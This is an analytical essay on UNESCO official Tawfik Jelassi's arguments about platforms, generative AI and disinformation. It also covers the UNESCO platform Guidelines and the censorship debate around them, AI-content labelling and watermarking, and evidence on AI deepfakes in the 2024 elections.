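# Tawfik Jelassi on generative AI, disinformation and threats to information integrity

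## Jelassi's role at UNESCO and his account of the threat

Tawfik Jelassi, a Tunisian business-school professor and former government minister, became UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information in July 2021. From 2023 he warned in speeches, interviews and an op-ed that digital platforms, and later generative AI, were spreading falsehood and hate speech faster than most countries could respond. He holds a doctorate in information systems from New York University, according to *Dr. Tawfik Jelassi*, a profile by the Broadband Commission, a UN body concerned with internet access. He was teaching at IMD, a business school in Lausanne, when UNESCO chose him. According to IMD (2021), he had earlier taught at INSEAD, served as dean of the business school of the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées in Paris, and chaired the mobile operator Ooredoo Tunisia. In 2014 and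 2015 he was minister for higher education, research and communication technologies in Tunisia's transitional government.

His UNESCO post covered freedom of expression, digital transformation and the use of technology in education. In the G20's *UNESCO offers recommendations for regulation and national policies on AI* (2024), an interview from a September meeting in Maceió, Brazil, he said that UNESCO has no regulatory power and offers recommendations that governments can turn into national policy. The UNESCO Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms of November 2023 are also recommendations of this kind. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Maria Gabriel appointed assistant director-general of Unesco* (2026) reported that UNESCO announced the former Bulgarian foreign minister Mariya Gabriel as his successor on 30 January 2026. She was to start in early March, and AICTO (2026), an Arab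 intergovernmental body for communication technology, described her meeting with its director in Paris that June. News and web searches turn up no public statement by Jelassi since the announcement.

### The terms he uses

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video when a user types a request. It draws on statistical patterns it learned when developers trained it on very large collections of existing material. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, stress that such systems can produce realistic material quickly and in large quantities. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows someone saying or doing what they did not. UNESCO calls deepfakes "digital forgeries", and UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a UN explainer, repeats the phrase.

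In the G20 interview, Jelassi distinguished disinformation, which is spread with a deliberate intention to lie, from misinformation, which is inaccurate information shared without meaning to mislead. A faked clip posted as disinformation can become misinformation when someone forwards it in good faith. Jelassi wanted action against both. His argument requires this because much of the damage he describes happens through people who mean no harm.

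"Information integrity" is the vaguest of his terms. It roughly means that people can find accurate, reliable information from many sources. *Integridade da informação*, a study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, traces the phrase's spread among international organisations and campaigners to about 2022. Its promoters wanted a positive goal alongside the fight against falsehood, but they have not settled what the phrase means. Brazil put it on the G20's agenda in 2024. According to O Mundo Diplomático's *Evento do G20 em São Paulo propõe ações de combate à desinformação* (2024), Jelassi preferred an older UNESCO formula, information as a public good, at a G20 seminar in São Paulo on 1 May that year. He said there that the hard part was turning the idea into concrete action.

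### From advertising to distrust

Jelassi set out his argument in parts, over about two years and before different audiences. Together, the parts form a causal chain that begins with how platforms make money. In an op-ed for Euronews on 18 April 2023, he recalled the years when people saw social media as a force for democracy, above all during the Arab Spring. He placed the change in the mid-2010s, when platforms began to compete for revenue by holding users' attention longer and using personal data to target advertisements at them. Under this model, a post that keeps users on the platform earns it money, whether or not the post is true.

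The op-ed also said that anger keeps people on platforms and that posts provoking outrage draw more sharing and engagement, which is lucrative. A ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees, will therefore promote such posts if its owner tunes it for engagement, even if nobody at the company prefers lies. Jelassi did not explain why falsehoods in particular would benefit, but the author of an invented story can make it as infuriating as he likes, while a reporter is limited to what happened.

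Jelassi cited as evidence a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on how much farther and faster falsehood travels than truth, and a 2021 study from the Oxford Internet Institute, on organised manipulation in dozens of countries. As he presents them, neither study separates the effect of the ranking software from people's choices about what to share. He therefore infers from the business model that algorithms cause the harm, which is reasonable, though platforms also work against their own incentive to some degree. In December 2024 he shared a panel in Riyadh with Sezen Yesil, a policy director at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the rough live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance and Elections* (2024), she spoke of some 40,000 employees working on safety and security, more than 20 billion dollars of investment,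 and a policy of reducing the reach of posts that fact-checkers mark down. Jelassi had granted in the op-ed that platforms had strengthened their safeguards, but complained that these remained inadequate and that platforms distributed them very unequally, leaving posts in many languages almost entirely unchecked.

Generative AI adds to the supply of disinformation. Jelassi told the G20 website in September 2024 that deepfakes were becoming more widespread with the use of AI. In an interview with the Brussels university VUB, online by late April 2025, he warned that people could use AI to mass-produce disinformation and hate speech. He did not spell out the economics, but the digital-rights organisation Access Now says in its analysis *AI Action Summit* that the tools lower the cost, time and skill needed to make somewhat convincing fakes. Ranking systems that favour provocative content then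 have far more of it to promote.

In Jelassi's account, influencers and ordinary users help spread disinformation. In Riyadh on 18 December 2024, he pointed to influencers with more than 50 million followers each and cited a study in which over half of what they posted had gone unverified. He said ordinary users become "amplifiers" when they like and share content without asking who made it and on what evidence. He told VUB that most influencers have no training in journalism and that some do not know what the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. Daniel Molokele, a Zimbabwean member of parliament on the Riyadh panel, raised a motive that Jelassi had not mentioned. Many live broadcasters and podcasters earn monthly pay that depends on audience interaction, so they profit from stirring emotion, as the platforms do. If Molokele is right, lack of training is only part of the problem, since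 a trained influencer would still earn more by provoking people.

Tekin, in *AI raises new risks, hopes for media, officials, experts say*, reports a kinder view of influencers from the Nigerian content creator Tobi Ayeni, who told UNESCO's press-freedom conference in Brussels in May 2025 that the best creators cite journalists and amplify their work. UNESCO itself acts as though many influencers can be won over. It had been running an online course for them since the autumn of 2024, and 10,000 people had signed up by the spring of 2025.

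In Jelassi's account, the final harm is a loss of trust. He said in Riyadh that the spread of disinformation and hate speech had cast doubt on election outcomes and democratic institutions. To explain how this happens, he cited Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, both there and with VUB. She says that without facts there is no truth, without truth no trust, and without trust no shared reality. Souza's *Desinformação é apontada como maior risco global para 2025, alerta Unesco* relays an interview from about May 2025 with the Brazilian news agency Agência Brasil, in which Jelassi compared falsehood to fire and said that a correction comes too late. He therefore emphasizes prevention and says the platforms have the first duty to act.

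The claim about trust is the least documented part of his case. Ressa's saying explains why trust would fall if facts lost their influence, but it does not show whether trust has fallen or by how much, and Jelassi gives no figure for trust in news in these statements. He also describes how platforms weaken journalism even without spreading falsehoods. He told the G20 website that advertising that once paid for newspapers and broadcasters now goes largely to Google and Meta. Liz Orembo, a researcher on African digital policy, similarly said in Riyadh that newsrooms that have lost revenue to the internet must also sort through more misleading material from it. People who gradually stop reading a local paper that has shrunk may be reacting to the effects of lost advertising as much as to deepfakes, and Jelassi does not try to separate the two causes.

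### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The April 2023 op-ed does not mention generative AI. ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a mass public, had been available for less than five months. UNESCO already had a position on AI, however, as its member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021 (Jelassi's G20 interview gives the year as 2018). At the time of the op-ed, Jelassi evidently saw the problem as one of platforms and their revenue.

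A year later in São Paulo, O Mundo Diplomático reported, Jelassi endorsed the concern of Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, about the misuse of AI during election campaigns. Fleming said AI was already powering the algorithms that amplify hateful posts and often limit the reach of true ones. Jelassi addressed deepfakes in September 2024 and influencers in December. By the time of the VUB interview, AI had become the main subject, and he presented it as a break with every earlier information technology.

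Some of that shift came from the occasion. VUB interviewed him ahead of the Brussels conference, whose announced theme was AI and press freedom, and the first question was about AI. His answers soon returned to his earlier themes. His two main examples of harm were the annulled presidential election in Romania and the violence in Myanmar. In both cases he blamed what digital platforms had allowed to circulate and did not mention generated content. Midway through, the interviewer remarked that the conversation had moved from journalism to platforms. In the Agência Brasil interview about a month later, AI came up, in Souza's account, only as a topic for a conference on digital government. The passages on disinformation were about platforms, borders and how fast lies spread, much as in 2023.

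The core of Jelassi's argument did not change. AI gave him a stronger reason for urgency and a new source of false material, but he still explained the spread of falsehoods by attention and ranking. Access Now supports this emphasis and sees distribution across large platforms as the real problem. It finds no solid evidence that generative tools have increased demand for disinformation, and no certainty that AI-made falsehoods persuade better than human ones. A million fakes would reach few people if no ranking system promoted them. On this view, his op-ed that left AI out had already identified the most important part of the problem, and AI makes that problem worse by an amount that is still uncertain.

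### The benefits he grants, and how far the machine learns alone

Jelassi also sees benefits in the technology. When the VUB interviewer pointed out that AI would transcribe their conversation and leave more time for research, he agreed and added that it could translate the article and help distribute it worldwide. In that sense, he said, AI democratises access to information. He was especially looking forward to an AI avatar at the Brussels conference. Tekin reports that the moderators there staged an AI-generated conversation with the novelist Aldous Huxley.

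His enthusiasm for access predates generative AI. He told the G20 website about connecting a remote Tunisian village to the internet as minister, and about young people there who cried with excitement. In the same interview he estimated that only 120 to 130 of the world's roughly 8,000 languages are available digitally, so cheap translation would greatly expand the access he values. He does not mention that the same tools translate fabrications into small languages as easily as news reports, and that these are the languages that platforms moderate least, by his 2023 account.

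He is more doubtful about using AI to check facts or moderate posts. He told VUB that algorithms have built-in biases, which outsiders cannot identify because companies keep the systems closed. His objection would weaken if companies opened their systems to inspection. Others on the Riyadh panel were less wary, including Lina Viltrakiene, Lithuania's ambassador for digital affairs, who wanted universities and businesses to build AI tools that detect manipulated media and coordinated fake accounts.

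Jelassi told VUB that AI differs from the printing press, television and the early web in three ways. It processes millions of pieces of information in a second, and its algorithms can imitate human thought and reasoning. The most important difference, he said, is that the machine learns "without human intervention", whereas people still controlled earlier technologies.

Part of this is correct. No programmer writes the rules by which a language model composes a sentence. During training, the software predicts something, such as the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve later predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No one approves the individual adjustments, and even the developers can explain only some of what results.

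People make the decisions around that automatic core, however. They choose and filter the training material. They then decide what behaviour to reward, write or commission example answers, and compare the model's responses, although developers now hand a good deal of this grading to other models. The finished system's internal numbers usually stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Someone gives it a task, even if it then carries out many steps alone, and someone decides whether to publish the result. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), goes through the same stages to show where things can go wrong, and its examples are also human interventions, though harmful ones: hostile actors can plant false narratives in training data, users can feed in falsehoods through their prompts, and people can manipulate the algorithms that balance the output.

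Jelassi also draws too sharp a contrast with earlier technology. The ranking algorithms in his 2023 op-ed were already learning from users' behaviour which posts would hold attention, and no editor approved each choice. Generative AI added the ability to make content as well as sort it. A UNESCO policy brief, *User empowerment through Media and Information Literacy responses* (2024), is more careful than Jelassi, referring to concerns about human agency and autonomy, which leaves open whether people will keep control or lose it. His own proposals depend on people being able to keep it. He asks platforms for transparency and wants independent bodies to oversee them, and both demands assume that identifiable people make the decisions that shape these systems.

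## The rules he asks for, and the free-speech objection

Jelassi wants platforms to open their systems to scrutiny, governments to regulate them through independent bodies, and users to check what they read before passing it on. In July 2025, he listed his principles as transparency, accountability, independent oversight, user empowerment, and content curation and moderation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Resilient Information Ecosystem* (2025).

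At a 2022 forum, John Okande of UNESCO's Nairobi office gave an example of the language neglect that Jelassi complains about. Okande said that platforms in Kenya moderated mainly in English and missed the local context. His team had trained moderators working with government agencies to fact-check posts in Swahili. His remarks are in the rough captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Day 1 Open Forum #70 Open Forum* (2022).

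According to Souza, Jelassi wants every country to regulate social networks and join an international pact. He told VUB that each country's rules should fit its own society and culture, but that many governments cannot get the large platforms to engage. The companies answer that they cannot follow 200 sets of rules. He sees UNESCO as the body that could bring governments and platforms together.

He proposes media and information literacy for users, meaning the skills of finding, questioning and judging information. He told VUB that UNESCO was working with more than 35 countries to add these skills to school curricula, and was promoting them in public spaces under the slogan "Think critically, click wisely". The course for influencers applies the same idea to people who supply information. He called this work a long-term effort and hoped its benefits would soon be visible. His figures count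 countries and enrolments, so they do not measure whether people now share fewer falsehoods.

### What the UNESCO Guidelines contain

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023) set out these demands in 148 numbered paragraphs. Platforms should assess their effect on human rights before major design changes, ahead of elections and during crises. They should publish how they moderate and rank posts, which removals governments have requested, and how many moderators know the local language. They should also give vetted researchers data and let users adjust what they see and appeal against decisions. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, promises moderators in all languages, including indigenous ones, in her foreword. The operative paragraph sets a lower minimum of moderation in "all major languages" of each market.

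UNESCO gives platforms a range of responses to posts that human rights law allows states to restrict. Platforms can offer reliable information alongside the post, flag doubts about its origin, stop promoting it, cut off its advertising income or, as a last resort, remove it.

States should also disclose their takedown requests and discourage officials from spreading disinformation. They should not shut down the internet, order platforms to monitor everything users post, or threaten moderation staff with criminal penalties. Any regulator should answer primarily to the legislature, with secure funding and members chosen on merit. It should examine a company's systems and leave decisions about whether particular posts are legal to a process that an independent court can review.

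UNESCO began consulting in September 2022. A conference in Paris the following February drew more than 4,300 people, according to UN News' *Internet for Trust Conference discusses guidelines for online platforms*, and by the end of three rounds UNESCO had received over 10,000 comments from 134 countries. The first drafting stage was nonetheless widely criticised for drawing on too narrow a range of views, according to *The final text of UNESCO's Guidelines* (2023), an analysis by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital. The first draft contained no duties for states.

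The organisation welcomed the final version, including the change of title from "regulating" platforms to their "governance", a term that leaves room for self-regulation and for schemes shared by industry and government. Jelassi, however, spoke of guidelines for governance "and regulation" in both the G20 and VUB interviews.

It is hard to establish which countries have used the Guidelines. In a February 2024 statement for the *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations*, Marielza Oliveira of UNESCO said that implementation had begun. In spring 2025 Jelassi told VUB that several countries, particularly in the Global South, were implementing the Guidelines. That July he said UNESCO was "about to start" pilot implementations. He named no country either time, and the later remark suggests that the earlier one described preparations. At the July session, Frédéric Bokobza of the French media regulator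 described the most concrete step. Digital Watch reports that a network of French-speaking regulators had met Meta, X, TikTok and Google in Abidjan and obtained commitments on moderation, transparency and local languages, but its report does not attribute those commitments to the Guidelines.

### The right-to-information argument

People who fear for free speech, Jelassi wrote in his 2023 op-ed, forget that it includes a right to receive information. His argument runs as follows:

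1. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, protects seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it.
2. Each time a ranking algorithm promotes misleading or hateful content to increase engagement, it breaches a user's right to seek and receive information.
3. Governments must protect that right, even against private companies.
4. Rules against such promotion therefore protect freedom of expression.

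The third premise is implicit in the op-ed, but UNESCO states it in the Guidelines. The first is simply what the treaty provides.

The second premise has a legal difficulty. The covenant binds only the states that have joined it, so strictly a company such as Meta cannot breach it. UNESCO bases the companies' responsibilities on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard that firms are expected to follow but that is not a treaty. The argument can still hold, because a state that lets companies destroy people's access to information may itself be failing in its duty. If the state responds by restricting speech, the covenant requires the restriction to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate to one of a short list of aims. The list includes protecting other people's rights, public order and public health, but not preventing falsehood for its own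 sake.

Being shown falsehoods is also different from being denied information. The covenant covers "information and ideas of all kinds", with no requirement that they be true, and a user who sees an invented story can usually still look up the real one. Jelassi's best answer would be that readers have limited attention. If ranking software fills a feed with invented stories, the reader sees less news, and a reader who relies on that feed may never learn what is missing.

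That answer is strongest where people depend on a single service. At the 2022 forum, Jelassi cited a figure that 78% of Brazilians used WhatsApp as their primary source of information. But WhatsApp's private chats show messages in the order they arrive, with no engagement ranking, so his argument does not apply to them.

The words "each time" make the claim too strong. It would be defensible if it were about a platform's overall effect on what people can find out. The argument also applies to a platform that wrongly buries a true post under pressure from a regulator, since that interferes with the right to receive information too.

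### The fear of censorship, and his replies

In February 2023 ARTICLE 19 (2023), a free-expression organisation, urged UNESCO to reconsider adopting the draft and to refrain from encouraging governments to use it. Access Now's *UNESCO’s guidelines for regulating digital platforms must center human rights* was less critical and saw a useful role for UNESCO if it consulted widely. Global Partners Digital describes the worry that the text would serve as a "rubber stamp". A government could pass a law against a loosely defined harm, cite UNESCO's approval, and use the law against its opponents. Platforms facing penalties would have good reason to remove too much content.

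The definitions are often loose. Okande told the 2022 forum that Kenya's official definition of hate speech was still vague enough to cause trouble in court. Serrano's *Protection vs. censorship* reports that Tirana Hassan, former head of Human Rights Watch, warned at Davos in 2025 that over-regulation could enable authoritarian control. But she also said that investing in moderation could be compatible with both the law and human rights.

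American critics go further and treat European-style rules themselves as censorship. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law, and four campaigners from entering the country. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American views.

At a session in 2022, Jelassi anticipated the charge of censorship and said he aimed both to regulate platforms and to safeguard free speech, which he called a "balancing act". Andrew Puddephatt, a principal drafter, gave a more substantial answer at the same session, saying that regulators would look at companies' systems and would not decide whether individual posts stay up.

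Jelassi's (2023) second reply, made in a speech, was that the Guidelines had "no legal standing" and were not a model law. His tone was softer than in 2022, when he had promised a global regulatory framework to inspire national regulators. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a text without legal force can still make a bad law look respectable.

His third and best-known reply came when VUB's interviewer raised Elon Musk's likely objection. Jelassi said that one person's freedom ends where another's begins, and that nobody hands every citizen a machine gun in the name of freedom. The comparison is a good argument against the view that freedom has no limits, but it does not help with the harder question of who decides what is harmful. Officials can recognise a machine gun without judging anyone's opinions, but a government that decides which claims are disinformation may be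 judging claims about itself.

He added that freedom of expression does not include freedom to spread misinformation. He defines misinformation as an error made in good faith, so his statement, taken literally, would deny protection to honest mistakes. The Guidelines are narrower and allow restrictions only on content that human rights law already permits states to restrict.

UNESCO is also more cautious than Jelassi about who should legislate. He wants every country to regulate platforms, but UNESCO wants countries to consider such laws only where the regulator can decide independently. A country whose government controls its regulators would have to ignore that condition to follow his advice, and his critics have such countries in mind.

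The critics changed the text, and the duties of states, the ban on general monitoring and the protection for encryption meet much of what they asked for. Global Partners Digital, which had pressed for the encryption protection, judged the result more balanced. The dispute has since moved to other UNESCO work. Szczepanski (2026), in *Regulating Without Laws*, criticises a later UNESCO study on Europe for favouring preventive regulation of speech through cooperation with platforms, largely outside the courts. If he is right, the study departs from a safeguard that made the Guidelines defensible.

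### Too vague, or too soft on the business model

Other critics think these UN initiatives are too modest. Ó Siochrú and Gurumurthy, in *Digital platforms versus democratic political discourse*, object that "information integrity" focuses attention on the accuracy of single items rather than on the system that produces and rewards them. They also warn that the concept could become "information security", with the state deciding what people may publish, but they accept that risk because they consider the danger from platforms greater.

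Their remedies are much stronger than Jelassi's. They would ban advertising based on surveillance of users, separate communication services from the companies' other data businesses, and fund non-profit platforms. Bot Populi criticises the UN Secretary-General's Global Principles for Information Integrity of June 2024, a separate document from UNESCO's, on related grounds. The principles urge platforms to reconsider their business models but leave the decision to the platforms, and they do not call on governments to penalise harmful behaviour. Bot Populi also doubts that more user control will achieve much, since many people keep the default settings and others may choose feeds that confirm what they already think.

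Much of this applies to the Guidelines too. UNESCO wants platforms to consider effects beyond engagement and to stop recommending content that states may lawfully restrict. It does not propose ending targeted advertising, even though Jelassi blamed that business model in his op-ed.

He has no direct reply to this criticism, but two of his remarks are relevant. He said in 2022 that the whole exercise would remain a declaration without the agreement of these "very powerful, very rich" companies. He also told the G20 website that UNESCO's proposals for funding journalism included discussions of taxes that could raise money for it. Such a tax would help newsrooms but not change the platforms' incentives.

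### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

Jelassi warns about deepfakes, but he does not propose labelling them in his op-ed, his G20 and VUB interviews or his July 2025 speech. The wording often associated with his office comes from a single sentence in UNESCO's Guidelines, which says that content "generated exclusively by machines" should carry a label. The sentence appears in a list of information that platforms should publish, mostly about advertising. Read strictly, "exclusively" would exempt a real video in which someone has replaced only the speaker's voice.

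The simplest method is a visible label. TikTok requires users to label AI-generated visual content and Meta asks users to disclose AI-made video and audio, according to *Current Developments on Labelling of AI-Generated Content*. Both rules depend on the uploader's honesty, and a propagandist has no reason to comply. In the Mozilla Foundation study *In Transparency We Trust?*, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) rated such labels poorly for this reason and because they may do nothing about harm that has already occurred.

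Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, describes three less visible techniques:

- A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator builds into its output. In an image it may be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text a slight statistical preference for certain words. A detector that knows the pattern can look for it. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can weaken the signal, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.
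- A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file and stores in a database. A platform can compare new uploads with the stored codes, but it can recognise only material that someone has already registered.
- Cryptographic metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of where it came from and how people edited it. Anyone can check whether the record has been altered. A screenshot leaves it behind, and some platforms strip it out when users upload a file.

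Google uses the first and third of these. Its representative at the July 2025 session described the company's SynthID watermark and C2PA, an industry standard for signed records. But a detector for one company's watermark will generally miss another's. EuroDIG's *Messages from Brussels* (2026), from a European forum on internet policy, concludes that no universal approach exists and that users' detection tools fail once someone moves a file to another platform. A reader who gets used to labels may also take an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

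Even a perfect label would only tell people how something was made. Experiments on whether this changes belief have had mixed results. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false. A label reading "false" had about three times the effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave some 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed their opinions just as much. People may use the label as a clue to reliability when they see only a headline, but they can judge a whole argument for themselves. The label did not help people tell true from false in either study.

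These results support the Center for Data Innovation's advice to target particular harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation, instead of labelling all AI content. They also make Jelassi's omission of labels less important. His advice to check the source before sharing applies equally to a deepfake and to an old photograph with a false caption.

### His objection to automated moderation

Jelassi calls a closed system a "black box". He told VUB that a fair information system that regulates itself is out of reach while the systems he distrusts stay closed. However, outside auditors can test a closed moderation system without seeing its code, by feeding it thousands of posts in different languages and dialects and counting its mistakes. UNESCO takes this approach in the Guidelines. It accepts automated moderation alongside human moderators, and asks for regular external audits of the automated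 system's accuracy and bias.

Jelassi's position is hard to reconcile with his demand for moderation in neglected languages. According to Serrano, European Commissioner Michael McGrath said at Davos that the top platforms moderated 1.6 billion pieces of content in 2024. That is more than four million a day. Human moderators could not handle that volume in a few languages, let alone hundreds. If an automated system works badly in Swahili, that is a reason to test and improve it, since most Swahili posts would go unchecked without one. His objection is stronger for fact-checking, where a hidden error about a disputed claim could mislead a whole country at once.

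### Voluntary guidance and binding law

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its hate-speech rules and replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. He called the fact-checkers politically biased. Boyer and Mansell (2025), in *Beyond Moderation*, saw the decision as proof of how much power a few company heads hold over public debate. Meta had run the fact-checking programme voluntarily, so it was free to end it. The UNESCO Guidelines recommend promoting independent fact-checking during elections, but they gave nobody the means to challenge Meta's decision.

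The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 does have legal force. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. As Puddephatt pointed out in 2022, it resembles UNESCO's approach because it deals with systems and processes. The Act does not oblige a platform to employ fact-checkers, but one that dropped them in Europe would have to show that it was still dealing with the risks. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, 120 million euros against X, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The last two are transparency failures, which the Guidelines also address. The Commission did not have to rule on the truth of any post.

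The EU's AI Act adds labelling duties. Its definition of a deepfake, quoted in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (Zolynski, 2026), includes places and events as well as people. It also covers altered video, which UNESCO's definition might miss because of the word "exclusively". Companies that build generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and professional users must disclose deepfakes. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, helped draft a code of practice that divides the duties in the same way. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. An anonymous forger outside Europe is unlikely to comply.

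The best argument for Jelassi's route is that few countries have the EU's market power. A small state that cannot get a platform to answer its letters may do better in a group, as the French-speaking regulators did in Abidjan. But that depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate and on the US government's attitude. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, having rejoined only in 2023. It objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to the admission of Palestine, and did not mention platform rules. UNESCO will lose the member with the most influence over Google, Meta and X, though the withdrawal cancels no obligation because the Guidelines never bound the United States.

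## The 2024 elections, his warnings and what AI fakes did

In his Euronews op-ed *Each time an algorithm favours misleading content*, Jelassi (2023) counted more than 90 elections due by the end of 2024, with over two billion people called to vote. He did not want "dealers in disinformation" to sway them. He warned that a handful of people operating armies of fake profiles could destabilise dozens of elections, citing "recent investigations" but naming none. He probably meant the February 2023 reporting on "Team Jorge", a group of Israeli contractors who told undercover journalists that they had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successfully. If so, part of his evidence was claims the contractors made while selling their services, which the journalists could only partly confirm.

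For their *Survey on the impact of online disinformation and hate speech* (2023), UNESCO and Ipsos questioned 8,000 internet users between 22 August and 25 September 2023, 500 in each of 16 countries that expected to vote the following year. Asked for up to two main sources of news, 56% named social media feeds and 44% television. In the five richest countries, 55% named television and 37% social media. Across all 16 countries, more respondents trusted television news (66%) than the news in their social media feeds (50%). Some 68% named social media as a place where disinformation was most widespread. In all, 85% were concerned about disinformation's influence on their fellow citizens, 87% feared that it would affect the coming campaign, and 87% believed that it had already had a major impact on their country's politics.

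These figures measure opinion, and people who worry about disinformation have not necessarily seen much of it. The averages also give Croatia's four million people the same weight as India's 1.4 billion. UNESCO's press release, *Online disinformation*, called the respondents "citizens", although Ipsos had interviewed only internet users, online. In Senegal or Bangladesh, where many voters were offline, that method makes social media look more dominant than it was. The release quoted Azoulay but not Jelassi. Neither the release nor Ipsos' own summary, *Elections & social media*, mentions generative AI.

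### The disagreement in Riyadh

Jelassi joined the panel in Riyadh on 18 December 2024, after nearly all of that year's elections had been held. The moderator asked each speaker what had worked that year and what had not. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Jelassi counted 75 elections and praised the turnout of young and first-time voters. He then listed three failures: the "exponential spread of disinformation and hate speech", attacks on journalists covering elections, and the digital inequality that kept women and people with disabilities from taking part. He did not list AI, but he mentioned it later when he described an online course on what AI does to elections. This was probably the course that Orbicom, a network of UNESCO-affiliated academics, announced in *Launch of the Massive Open Online Course on Freedom of Expression* (2024). That course included lessons on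 AI-generated hate speech.

Later summaries made Jelassi sound more alarmed about AI than he does in the captions. The Internet Governance Forum's official report attributes warnings about deepfakes to speakers from Meta and UNESCO, but the captions contain no warning about them from Jelassi. Digital Watch's *Election integrity in the digital age* (2024) attributes to him a quotation about democracy faltering that is also missing from the captions.

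Sezen Yesil of Meta had spoken just before him. She recalled that at the start of the year many people had feared deepfakes and AI-generated campaigns, and said the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". Less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified was AI-generated.

She and Jelassi could both have been right, since disinformation could have grown quickly while AI produced very little of it, though he gave no figure for the growth. The forum's official conclusions matched her view on AI. Others on the panel were less reassured. Lina Viltrakiene of Lithuania complained of deepfaked statements by leading politicians, and Daniel Molokele said that the average person in Zimbabwe still found it very hard to tell an AI-generated story from a real one, and that corrections arrived too late.

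Meta's figure, published two weeks earlier for the year's major elections, covers only posts that partner fact-checkers chose to examine. It counts posts, not views, so a widely seen fake counts the same as one that nobody watched. A fact-checker may recognise a cloned voice, but a false text written by a chatbot looks like any other false text and was probably counted in the remaining 99%. Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a review for the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, found that Meta's account gave little detail and noted that the other platforms had not published full reports. Meta also sells AI tools, so it had an interest in a low number. Even so, the true share would have to be many times higher for AI to be a main source of the falsehoods on Meta's platforms.

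### Three counts of AI in the 2024 elections

Researchers outside the companies also counted cases. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, published *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The highest-sounding claim comes from *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute.

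| Count | What it includes | Period and place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIE | Every political use of generative AI that the media reported, helpful uses included | 2024; 50 countries with competitive national elections | 215 incidents; at least one in 80% of the countries |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | All cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED | 2024; worldwide | 78 cases, 39 of them without intent to deceive |
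| German Marshall Fund | AI-made images, sound and video, with one entry for a whole campaign | From September 2023; worldwide | 133 entries in 30 countries; a "significant" campaign in 39% of elections |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions. IPIE's 80% would include a country where a candidate openly used AI to translate a speech. The German Marshall Fund leaves out text but includes the last months of 2023. *Spitting Images*, the Fund's method statement, shows that "significant" meant enough attention to produce international news coverage or a fact-check. Lindsay Gorman of the Fund addressed a session for parliamentarians in June 2025, and according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Digital deceit* (2025), by then the finding was that over a third of the 2024 elections saw "major" deepfake campaigns. Coverage is a poor measure of a campaign's size, and the Fund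 itself noted that many of the fakes, especially the images, were not very believable, and that artistic campaign promotion was as common as deception.

All three counts depend on journalists, so they partly reflect how much the press reported. The Fund, which relied mainly on English-language media, logged 36 deepfakes for the American election and four for the British one. IPIE's highest totals, 30 each, were for India and the United States, and Van Damme lists sparse news coverage among the likely reasons why some countries had one incident or none. Campaigns also have little incentive to reveal that they used AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Democracy Initiative* found when it tried to count incidents in six countries.

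IPIE's most quoted result is that 69% of the incidents had a harmful role. That figure counts incidents "described" or "portrayed" as harmful in the reports the panel collected, and editors give more space to a scandal than to a translated speech. In its press release, IPIE (2025) accepted that the effect of generative AI on any particular election remains difficult to measure. Van Damme presents all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although a quarter came from parties and candidates, and some of those were attempts to inform voters.

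Kapoor and Narayanan judged that 19 of 22 cases of campaigning with AI aimed to improve the campaign's materials and not to mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to speak to voters, and told them so. Such classifications involve judgement, however. The cases marked non-deceptive in their table, *WIRED data*, include a fake video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister, and media, shared by associates of the ruling party, of an opposition politician singing in jail. Another reader might classify both as deceptive, which would make more than half the cases in the table deceptive.

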